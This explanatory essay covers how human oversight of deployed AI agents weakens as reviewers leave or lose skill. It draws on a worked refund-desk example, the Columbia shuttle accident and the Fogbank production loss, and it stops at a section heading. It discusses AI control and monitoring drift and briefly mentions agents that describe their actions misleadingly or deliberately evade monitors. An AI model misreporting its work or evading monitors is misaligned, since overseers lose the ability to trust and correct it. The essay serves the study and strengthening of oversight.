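# AI oversight that degrades gracefully when staff and expertise are lost

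## How oversight of deployed AI works and how it loses capacity

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what it does in everyday use and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. The term covers the people who check, their tools and their authority to intervene. Developers cannot test a flexible AI system on everything it will meet after release, so these people do much of the work of catching mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

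The people who oversee a deployed AI system can leave, lose their skill or fall behind, and the system will keep running at full speed unless someone has arranged otherwise. One such arrangement is graceful degradation, an idea from engineering, in which the system does less as the capacity to oversee it shrinks.

### A refund, from agent to reviewer

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to work through a task in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions Harmony, a customer service agent used by the broadcaster SiriusXM, which can give refunds and pass cases to other handlers. The refund desk described below and its numbers are invented.

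A customer writes that the company has charged her twice and asks for $340 back. The company's AI agent looks up her account, finds two charges, reads the refund policy and drafts a refund. The agent can pay out only up to $200 on its own, so the case goes to a human reviewer, who can reject what the agent proposes. This handoff is called escalation. A spending limit is one trigger for it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two others: the agent can ask for help when a request is unclear, and the software that coordinates the agents can call for review when it detects odd behaviour or mounting costs.

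The case waits in a queue. When the reviewer opens it, she reads the customer's message, the account record and the agent's proposal, and notices that the second charge belongs to another account in the same household. She rejects the refund. The agent then writes to the customer, and a log records her decision.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list the conditions needed for that rejection to happen. The relevant facts must be available to the reviewer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. She must also be able to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. Each condition can fail separately. If the screen shows only the agent's own summary, she won't see the household account, and agents sometimes describe their actions misleadingly. If she can approve or reject single refunds but cannot pause the agent, she cannot stop a fault that affects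 every refund that morning. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions.

Researchers disagree about what counts as oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which belongs to policy and management or comes after the event. Approving a refund before the money goes out is closer to control under their definitions. The distinction matters in practice because an audit next month will find the bad refund but won't get the money back. However, the same few people often do both jobs, and their departure weakens both, so a broader definition of oversight that includes control is more useful for studying lost capacity. Gaube and colleagues also use the broader definition and add that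 oversight usually has several layers: one person checks single outputs, another looks for patterns across weeks of them, and a compliance officer enforces the rules.

Oversight capacity is the number of cases a team can review properly in a given time. Suppose the refund desk has six reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing, and a proper review takes ten minutes. The desk can then handle 216 cases a day. If the agent escalates 200, the desk can review them all, with room for only 16 more. A review by someone who no longer recognises a household account doesn't count towards capacity, even if it takes the full ten minutes.

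How much work the team must review depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. A company that switched from the second to the first could see its review load rise by about a third, which it could not have predicted from their accuracy alone.

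A trigger is a threshold, set in advance, at which the operation must change mode, such as the oldest waiting case reaching two days old. A fallback state is the reduced mode it then enters. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and tracking measures that include the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the agent. Once the load passes the limit, the system must add delay, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

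### Three losses that feed one another

If one of the six reviewers resigns, capacity falls to 180 cases a day, while 200 still arrive. The remaining five can keep spending ten minutes on each case and leave 20 more unreviewed every day, or they can clear the queue by cutting the average review to nine minutes. With four reviewers, the average would have to fall to just over seven. Reviews can get shorter without anyone ordering it, since a growing backlog appears on a manager's screen as a problem, while shorter reviews appear, if at all, as higher productivity. The person who left may also have been the one who knew about household accounts and never wrote that knowledge down.

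Overseers can lose skill even when nobody leaves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the mechanism in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its human operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that oversight "degrades the overseer". *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The argument is persuasive, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and some of the findings they collect are early. Which skills people lose, and how fast, has to be measured task by task.

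Backlogs grow when work arrives faster than reviewers complete it, which can happen even to a fully staffed, expert team. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound. At the refund desk, each hire adds capacity for 36 cases a day. If escalations grow by 5% a month, 200 a day becomes about 359 after a year and 645 after two. To keep up, the desk must grow from six reviewers to ten in the first year and to eighteen in the second. The argument assumes that anyone may submit work, as with a journal or a public reporting scheme. A company that runs its own agent is better placed because it can slow the agent down, though it may choose not to.

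These losses reinforce each other. Each departure raises the workload of everyone who stays. Heavier workloads shorten reviews and leave less time for training, because the people who could teach a recruit have the longest queues. If an experienced reviewer gives half of each day to a newcomer, the desk loses 18 reviews a day until the newcomer can work alone, so hiring reduces capacity before it increases it. According to Reid and colleagues, repeated approval requests then wear down attention until review becomes a reflex, and over time reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to judge the outputs at all. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight may also feed back into the training of later AI systems and be reinforced there. Overworked and undertrained reviewers may then resign, adding to the workload of those who remain. This last step is a reasonable inference from other kinds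 of work, but it has the least direct evidence.

Sending more cases to people does not solve the problem. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that review quality drops when approval requests become too frequent or too hurried, so a company that escalates every case may get less real checking than one that escalates a fifth of them.

### What counts as graceful degradation

Graceful degradation is a planned, visible reduction in what a system does as its resources shrink, with the most important protections kept longest. The closest term in the international electrotechnical vocabulary is "fail-soft", which Electropedia's *fail-soft* (2015) defines as "capable of prioritized, gradual termination of affected functions". For oversight, the order in which functions are dropped matters most. A refund desk that drops its fraud checks first because they take longest cuts its work gradually but in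 the wrong order.

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) define the neighbouring ideas precisely in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. A system is fail-degraded under a particular combination of faults if it is safe and still doing its job, but performs below the level expected of a system without faults. Their example is a car's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. A system is fail-safe if it stops its normal function and moves to a well-defined safe condition. Other definitions of fail-safe are looser, and some would include limp-home mode, but stopping is the useful part of the idea. Railway engineers built it into signals in the nineteenth century, as IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* recounts, so that a broken wire made the signal show "stop".

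Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015) defines the term as the "provision of more than one means for performing a function", which at the refund desk means a spare reviewer or a second opinion on large refunds. Redundancy delays a shortage of capacity but doesn't affect what happens once the shortage begins. It also works poorly when the spares share a weakness. For example, two reviewers who learned the job from the same agent-written summaries will probably miss the same household account.

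The main danger is silent degradation, in which the procedure stays the same on paper while reviewers check less and less. At the refund desk with four reviewers and seven-minute reviews, the company still pays refunds on time and a named person still approves each large one, so performance measured by output is nominal. But the safety is gone, and in the notation of Stolte and colleagues the score may already have fallen from 1 to −1 without any change that a customer or manager could see. Manheim and Homewood describe the end point as a system that includes people only "to check a box". One way to detect the decline is to plant known errors in the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch, a test that Reid and colleagues recommend.

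All of these labels describe how a system responds to a specified loss, not the system in general, as Stolte and colleagues insist. The same desk may degrade gracefully when one reviewer leaves but silently when three leave.

### Four kinds of fallback state

University of Pisa lecture slides on dependable computing list slow, limited and emergency service as examples of degraded modes. For oversight, it helps to sort fallback states by what the operation gives up.

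| Fallback state | At the refund desk | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | Refunds over $200 wait until the next working day | Speed |
| Narrower | The agent handles cancellations but no disputed charges | Some kinds of case |
| Smaller in volume | The agent accepts a fixed number of refund requests a day | Some cases of every kind |
| Stopped | The agent pays no refunds | The whole service |

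A company short of oversight capacity can slow down, narrow the range of cases it handles, cut volume, or stop. It can also combine these responses, and the choice depends on what it has lost. Slowing down suits a temporary surge, but it only lengthens the queue after a permanent loss of staff, unless it also holds back new work. Narrowing suits a loss of skill, because the company can give up the cases that nobody left can judge. Cutting volume to fit the remaining capacity, which engineers call load shedding, suits a shortage of staff. Stopping is the simplest to carry out, but it is safe only if the people who depend on the service can manage without it, and a customer waiting for rent money may not be able to.

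One common response is to raise the agent's limit. Going from $200 to $400 would shrink the queue at once, but the agent would then do more without review just when fewer people were watching it. This is the opposite of a fallback state, though it can look like one. Reid and colleagues do favour letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and a company may have good reasons for a higher limit. Those reasons should concern the risk of the refunds rather than the length of the queue.

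### When demand exceeds the plan

Fallback states are designed for losses that someone foresaw, but resilience engineering, a field that grew out of the study of accidents and high-risk work, is also concerned with unforeseen ones. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), David Woods of Ohio State University defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprise events challenge its boundaries. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance when events push the system past what it can handle. In an interview with Increment, *Dr. David D. Woods*, he associates graceful degradation with robustness, as a way of withstanding a threat that the designers already understand.

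Suppose a billing fault charges 4,000 customers twice overnight. No trigger covers it, and at 216 reviews a day the desk would need almost four weeks to review them all. The cases are identical, but a team already at its limit has nobody free to notice. A team with some slack borrows two people from the fraud department, works out that the cases are the same, checks a sample thoroughly and approves the rest as a batch. Woods saw hospital emergency rooms reorganise themselves in a similar way after mass casualties.

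Woods calls that condition saturation, and proposes measuring the risk of it by comparing the remaining room for manoeuvre with what current and future demands will require. His evidence comes mostly from case studies, and he gives no figure for how much room is enough. The idea does explain why spare capacity is so easy to lose. It looks like waste when demand is low, and managers under pressure to produce may remove it without knowing what it was for. In the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's model, this is one of the ways an organisation drifts towards the limit of safe operation.

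Four questions make it possible to compare a refund desk with, say, a control room. Did it lose people, skill, or the time to use that skill? A new hire makes up for lost staff time much sooner than for lost expertise. Who noticed the loss, and did they learn of it from a measurement or from an accident? What was the fallback, if there was one? How did capacity return? The last question is easy to neglect, because a team that has just emerged from a crisis wants to go back to normal. Some of the engineers whose work Stolte and colleagues review require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until someone deliberately resets it. At the refund desk, the agent would stay on restricted duty until the new reviewers had shown, on planted errors, that they could catch what their predecessors caught.

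## NASA before the Columbia accident: safety margins lost under budget pressure

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts on board. During launch, 81.7 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken through the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure from the inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to NASA's history and organisation as to the foam. Much of it describes how the people who checked the shuttle became fewer and less independent over ten years while flights continued.

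Jens Rasmussen had described this kind of decline six years earlier as everyday work migrating towards the limit of safety. Safety researchers now usually call it drift.

### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, objected to explaining accidents as lists of human errors. People who write instructions cannot foresee local conditions, so workers hardly ever follow them to the letter, and an investigator can always find somebody who broke a rule. He proposed describing instead the space within which people choose how to do their work and the pressures on them within it.

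Three boundaries enclose that space: the point where the organisation costs too much to run and fails economically, the point where the staff have more work than they can bear, and the point where the work stops being safe. Rasmussen calls the last of these the boundary of functionally acceptable performance.

Within these limits, people experiment by changing the order of a task or skipping a step that seems pointless. Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random motion of gas molecules, but two pressures give them a direction. Management pushes for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to spend less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push work towards the safety boundary. At the refund desk, a reviewer who stops opening the account record saves two minutes and saves the company money, and on most days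 nothing bad happens.

That last point explains why people inside cannot see the boundary. Engineers protect hazardous systems with several independent safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. When one safeguard lapses, the others still hold, so the lapse has no visible effect. How close one person is to danger also depends on which safeguards people in other departments have let lapse. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Separate decisions about its loading, passenger numbers, timetable and docking each made sense to the people who made them, but none of them could see the combined effect. He concluded that preventing the final error would probably only have postponed the accident, because some other ordinary variation would have set it off.

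A wider safety margin tends not to last, because people adapt and use it up, and safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they continue. Rasmussen therefore preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise near it. He thought working close to a known limit could be safer than keeping a large margin that wears away unpredictably. However, he said methods for locating the boundary existed mainly for tightly structured systems such as power plants. The problem was still open for looser kinds of work, which would include reviewing an AI agent's decisions.

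### A decade of cuts, each with a reason

In early 1991, less than three years after shuttle flights resumed following the 1986 loss of Challenger, NASA set out to cut the shuttle's cost by 3–5% a year. There was a feeling that the agency had overreacted to Challenger and built a bloated safety programme. The pressure then grew as NASA's budget stayed flat and the International Space Station took priority. From 1994, the White House budget office insisted that the station's overruns come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. Over a decade, the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole.

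The Board published the programme's staff numbers year by year:

| Shuttle programme staff | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA's own employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at Kennedy Space Center | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

NASA's own employees, whose work included checking the contractors, fell from one for every seven contractor staff to one for every nine. The shuttle flew seven times in both fiscal 1993 and fiscal 2001, but by 2001 the workforce was 40% smaller and the vehicles were older and needed more maintenance.

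Each step had a justification. An outside review in 1994 found that the early savings came mainly from efficiencies. NASA's own review then concluded that the agency could cut another 5,900 people without compromising safety. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended considerably less NASA oversight. A gradual loss of safety margins is hard to argue against while it is happening, because a critic has to show that the current cut goes too far when the one before it did not.

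Kraft's committee also wanted a single business to run shuttle operations, when NASA was managing 86 contracts with 56 firms. In October 1996 NASA signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. The company took over many inspections that NASA employees had done, and the agency moved from checking work directly to following it through reviews and statistics. NASA called the contractor's role "oversight" and its own "insight". It dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspection points. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over managing the contract.

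José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton in 1995 to warn against this. NASA had always used two engineering teams there, one from the contractor and one from the government, to check each other's work, and he thought that removing this check would affect safety. The Board found no evidence that merging the contracts had by itself added technical risk, but it did find that the transfer of responsibilities had created barriers to communication and weakened NASA's in-house engineering.

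NASA's safety staff had never had much independence. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990, and NASA had still not changed it in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation in place of the "silent safety" system that the Challenger commission had criticised.

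NASA noticed that it had cut too far. A review team it set up in 1999, after two close calls on one flight, reported that some technical areas were "one-deep", with only one qualified person. In early 2000, about three years after the deepest cuts, the agency stopped cutting and began to hire several hundred people.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

The shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam that could endanger the vehicle. Even a thumbnail could mark some of the heat-resistant tiles. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that technicians had to replace more than 300. Engineers later said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known about the debris beforehand. But the shuttle landed safely, and so did the next flights. The Board had images of 79 missions, and they showed foam loss on 65.

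NASA staff at first logged serious foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which meant someone had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. This requirement gradually weakened. In 1983 a large piece came off the bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank joins the shuttle, and staff closed the anomaly after repairing the shuttle's tiles, with no mention of fixing the foam. In 1992 NASA launched a mission for the first time with a foam anomaly still open. After two flights in 1993, staff closed anomalies partly because the debris was "in-family", meaning within past experience.

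In October 2002 a foot-long piece of foam came off the same ramp and damaged part of a booster rocket. Photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly. Managers instead assigned an "action", a weaker category that did not hold up the next launch. The explanation was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after the following flight, which was Columbia's last.

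At the review before the November launch, managers were told in slides that foam loss had never endangered a flight and that the ramp's design had not changed, although it had. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% probability that the foam would stay on. The Board later counted every flight with usable pictures, including Columbia's last, and found that the left ramp had shed foam on seven of 72, about 10%.

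Past success was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. NASA knew of four earlier losses of bipod foam, all harmless. If, for illustration, one such loss in five would destroy a shuttle, the chance of four harmless losses in a row would still be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the Challenger accident. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online guide to these theories, summarises her case. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on 14 of the 24 flights before the accident, although the design called for no failures. Engineers tracked the damage, nothing worse followed, and managers approved waivers. People at NASA grew so used to the damage that they stopped seeing it as a deviation.

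Normalization of deviance and drift are overlapping but distinct ideas. Vaughan's normalization of deviance happens when a group repeatedly sees a departure from its own rules and comes to regard it as normal. Rasmussen's drift is the movement of work towards danger, whether or not anyone has looked at the danger and accepted it. Cutting headquarters staff from 120 to 12 was drift, and it didn't require anyone to change their view of foam. The foam decisions were both drift and normalization, and they left a record of changing labels. An outsider can catch that sort of change by comparing a group's records with the original rule. Drift may leave no such record, so somebody has to measure the remaining safety margin.

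### Sixteen days in orbit

NASA's photo analysts spotted the foam strike on the second day of Columbia's flight. It was the largest they had ever seen, but no picture showed the damage. Over the next few days, NASA and contractor staff made three separate requests for images of the wing from outside sources such as the military. One manager had a Defense Department contact start looking for suitable equipment, but a more senior manager stopped the effort. According to the Board, managers paid more attention to who was asking for the pictures than to why. NASA usually required proof that the shuttle was safe, but engineers now had to prove that it was unsafe, and they needed the pictures to do that.

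Lost expertise also weakened the damage assessment. The engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical model not designed for such a large piece of debris. Boeing had recently moved responsibility for Crater from an experienced group in California to a newer one in Houston, which was handling a flight alone for the first time. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed that the model overestimated damage. Experienced users might have known how far to trust the model, since this is tacit knowledge that seldom gets into a manual. The Houston group made little use of the California group, partly because of how the contracts worked.

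The other safeguards were formally in place but did not work. Safety representatives attended the meetings but challenged nothing. Mission managers were supposed to meet every day but met only five times in 16 days. On 24 January they were told that the foam posed no safety issue, and the official minutes of that meeting do not mention the foam strike. In 1988, after debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, mission control had asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. Columbia carried no arm on its last flight, so images taken from outside the shuttle were more important.

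Pictures might not have saved the crew. At the Board's request, NASA studied a rescue by Atlantis and a repair in orbit, and the Board concluded that a safe return might have been possible. Atlantis would have had to launch with the same risk of foam loss.

### Taking waivers away from the programme

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority, responsible for all technical requirements and every waiver of them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal. The proposal would take these decisions away from the people under the most cost pressure. A task force had suggested a similar scheme in 2002, in which an independent safety office would hold one of three "keys" to each launch. The Board thought that scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop launch preparations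 or intervene during a flight.

After the accident NASA gave such authority to its chief engineer, and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical authorities with funding separate from the programmes they check. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank again, though it missed the shuttle. This time NASA suspended flights for about a year while engineers worked on the tank. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew. The new authority does not fully explain this record, since NASA also changed the tank and began to inspect the heat shield in orbit.

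A refund desk could apply the principle with little effort by requiring someone outside the refunds department to sign off on any increase in the agent's $200 limit. That person's budget and bonus would not depend on how quickly refunds are processed.

### Is drift visible only afterwards?

Some safety researchers think that theories of drift owe much of their appeal to hindsight. Sidney Dekker, quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, argues that departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as often as they precede accidents. An investigator who knows that an accident happened can easily find departures and call them causes. Erik Hollnagel goes further and says that variation in practice is normally "a drift to success", as people learn to handle situations the rules do not cover. *Rasmussen and practical drift* replies that drift includes changes in priorities and in how people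 perceive risk, as well as broken procedures. This is a fair reply, but broadening the theory also makes it harder to disprove.

The Columbia case gives the critics some support. The Board knew that an accident had followed the cuts, and it did not compare the shuttle with programmes that cut staff just as deeply and had no accident. Opinion at the time of the cuts was also divided. A 1994 analysis called the early budget cuts a "healthy tightening up". In 1995 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety advisers, attacked the Kraft report for complacency, but in November 1996 it concluded that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

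Other warnings were more specific. The 1999 review team told NASA to guard against accepting risk "solely because of prior success", which is what managers did with the foam three years later. So people inside the agency recognised this type of mistake in advance. They did not predict that foam would be the cause or when an accident would happen, and the theory can't reasonably be expected to predict those details.

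What the theory can do is tell a team what to measure. Rasmussen noted that nuclear engineers cannot learn safety from past meltdowns, because there are far too few. They work out in advance which safeguards the design relies on, and then check each safeguard during operation. A lapse counts as a finding even if no harm has followed, which removes much of the hindsight problem. Several such signs were available at NASA before Columbia's launch, and an AI review team could record equivalents:

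| Sign at NASA before or during the last flight | What an AI review team could record |
|---|---|
| Staff accepted foam losses that broke the design rules | Number and age of exceptions to the agent's limits |
| The explanation of the October 2002 foam loss slipped past two launches | Overdue audits and fixes while the agent keeps running |
| Mission managers met five times in 16 days | Scheduled checks that nobody carried out |
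| Each NASA employee had more contractor staff to watch | Cases arriving, compared with cases the team can review properly |

Most of these figures could come from logs and staff rotas. Resignations, such as those at AI laboratories in 2026, would immediately lower the capacity figure. The shuttle's records have no close equivalent to review time, but review software can easily log when a case opens and when the reviewer decides.

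The shuttle case exposes weaknesses in these measures. A count of formal anomalies would have looked better after October 2002, because managers gave the foam loss a lesser label. It is safer to count the events themselves, such as refunds the company later had to reverse, under a fixed definition. If average review time falls from ten minutes to seven, the reviewers may have become careless or, as Hollnagel would expect, good at the job.

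Planted errors can help a team tell improvement from drift. If reviewers work faster and still catch as many known mistakes, the change is probably an improvement, but if they catch fewer, the team has evidence of drift before any customer has been harmed. The test needs enough planted errors, because a fall from nine caught out of ten to seven could easily be chance, while a fall from 45 out of 50 to 35 probably isn't. The team should also choose the acceptable catch rate beforehand, or it may come to accept a falling rate as NASA came to accept foam strikes.

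### Drift in the oversight of AI

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies this family of theories to an AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software. One of its methods is to look for ways ordinary variation in several jobs can add up to a failure when nobody has done anything clearly wrong. In its model, one group sets the policies and permissions that govern everything else, from the agent's access to the human review of its code.

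They call their main finding on drift "correlated control drift". Over weeks and months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and review requirements stay the same while the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken the safeguards together. A fault that gets past one check then becomes more likely to get past the rest.

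In another of their patterns, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly because the developer has replaced its underlying model with a newer one. The monitoring remains tuned to the old model. In Rasmussen's terms, the safety boundary has moved towards the reviewers, even though they are working exactly as before. A team that watches only for slow trends would miss this, so it makes sense to repeat the planted-error test after every change of model.

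Carlucci and colleagues also found that the safety frameworks and other documents AI developers publish name a role with the power to widen an AI system's deployment, but none with the power to narrow it. A developer may well have someone with that second power and not mention it in public. If it does not, it lacks the kind of person the Columbia Board wanted NASA to have, someone who can say no from outside the programme.

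Their analysis rests on public documents about how oversight should work, and they say they have not confirmed the drift in practice. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors. To test for the drift, they want developers to record the number and age of exceptions, the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the delay between an alert and a response. Auditors would see the full figures in confidence, and the public would get summaries. At present, only the developers have the operational data needed for this check.

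## The Fogbank material: manufacturing knowledge lost when staff retired

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, after production had stopped, whereas NASA lost staff while the shuttle was still flying. In the early 1990s the government decided to close the Fogbank plant, and the people who had run it retired or moved on, but within about a decade the country needed more of the material.

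Fogbank is the code name for a material used in the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched Trident II missiles. Its composition and purpose are classified, so public accounts describe the manufacturing trouble only in general terms. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts think Fogbank is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, and that it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb.

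In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, shows that the agency recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's biggest risks from the start. There were few records of how staff had made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone with production expertise had left. The only old facility remaining was a small pilot plant for making test quantities.

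### Half the planned time to relearn

NNSA planned to open a new plant at its Y-12 site in Tennessee by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. In the meantime, staff would practise in the pilot plant and researchers would develop a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The W76 programme manager had no authority over the construction. NNSA ran the pilot plant until 2003, moved the money to other warheads, and then paid for some further work from 2004. That work showed that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, but it was less extensive than planned.

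The agency had dropped the substitute early because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. The Navy also preferred a material that had already worked in nuclear tests. In its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, NNSA cautioned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort, "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and plants, but it still missed the September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead by a year. GAO put the cost at $69 million. Fixing production cost $22 million and a belated attempt at the substitute cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby. Part of that paid to maintain its technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to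 build.

GAO mainly blamed management. It pointed out that the delay in opening the plant matched the delay to the programme almost exactly, and that NNSA might have avoided the overruns by following its own plan. This is a serious alternative to blaming the retirement of experts, but the two explanations are compatible. NNSA needed time to relearn the lost knowledge, and poor management used up half of that time.

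### The impurity

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W76's nuclear components, published its account of the repair in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to TWZ, most of the original production staff were no longer available, so a new team reconstructed the process from historical records. Their Fogbank was purer than the original and did not work as intended.

Investigators traced the problem to one impurity. The original purification had left some of it in the material, slightly changing the structure in a way that a later production step depended on. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled the impurity. Modern purification removed more of it, so the quality fell. The team then worked out how much the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

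The Los Alamos account suggests that the original workers did not know about the impurity either, since they had run into similar production failures themselves. If so, interviewing every retiree would not have revealed the cause. But someone who had handled hundreds of batches might have recognised the failure and remembered what the team tried last time.

So the country had lost both knowledge in people's heads and a working process that gave the right result for reasons nobody understood. A refund desk could lose something similar if designers tidying up its review screen removed a column that no manual mentions, without realising that reviewers glance at it to spot two accounts in one household.

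### Tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of the bomb

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, said that "we can know more than we can tell". Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and pass on "by impersonal means". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this definition from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi.

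*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". According to the paper, designing them takes judgement as well as physics, and designers acquire this judgement by practising and by working with people who already have it. If design work stops and no new generation learns it, the judgement is lost when the people who have it die. A country that started again would have the textbooks but would have to go through something like the original invention.

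Their evidence comes from history and from interviews with weapons designers. Their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

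These comparisons don't isolate the effect of missing know-how. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, so missing know-how can explain only part of the four years. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds the case of the Livermore laboratory in California. Its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's documents, yet their first two nuclear tests failed. But they were deliberately trying new materials and techniques, which would have made failure more likely anyway.

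Dennis concludes, more modestly, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The evidence supports this conclusion better, and it is roughly what happened with Fogbank.

### Costly but reversible

NNSA denied GAO's statement that it "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". It responded in a set of questions and answers published in August 2009, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces. The agency conceded that retirements had complicated the work, but described its problems as the normal difficulties of starting up a complex process. It said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

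Part of this dispute is about what "knowledge" means. NNSA had enough records to reconstruct a procedure, but the warhead programme needed the ability to make usable Fogbank, which NNSA did not have until 2008.

NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further than NNSA and argues that production only needed some emphasis. This underrates the difficulty, because Code Blue put plenty of emphasis on production in 2007 and still missed its deadline. But NukeWatch is right that the loss wasn't permanent, since NNSA delivered the last of the refurbished warheads in 2018.

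Several circumstances made this loss easier to recover from. The Navy could keep its old warheads in service for another year by replacing ageing parts. NNSA discovered that its batches were faulty before it had completed any refurbished warheads, and it had tens of millions of dollars to spend on the problem. A team that reviews an AI agent's work may have none of these advantages. The agent keeps proposing refunds every day while new reviewers learn, and a refund looks the same whether or not it was reviewed well.

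### What written records leave out

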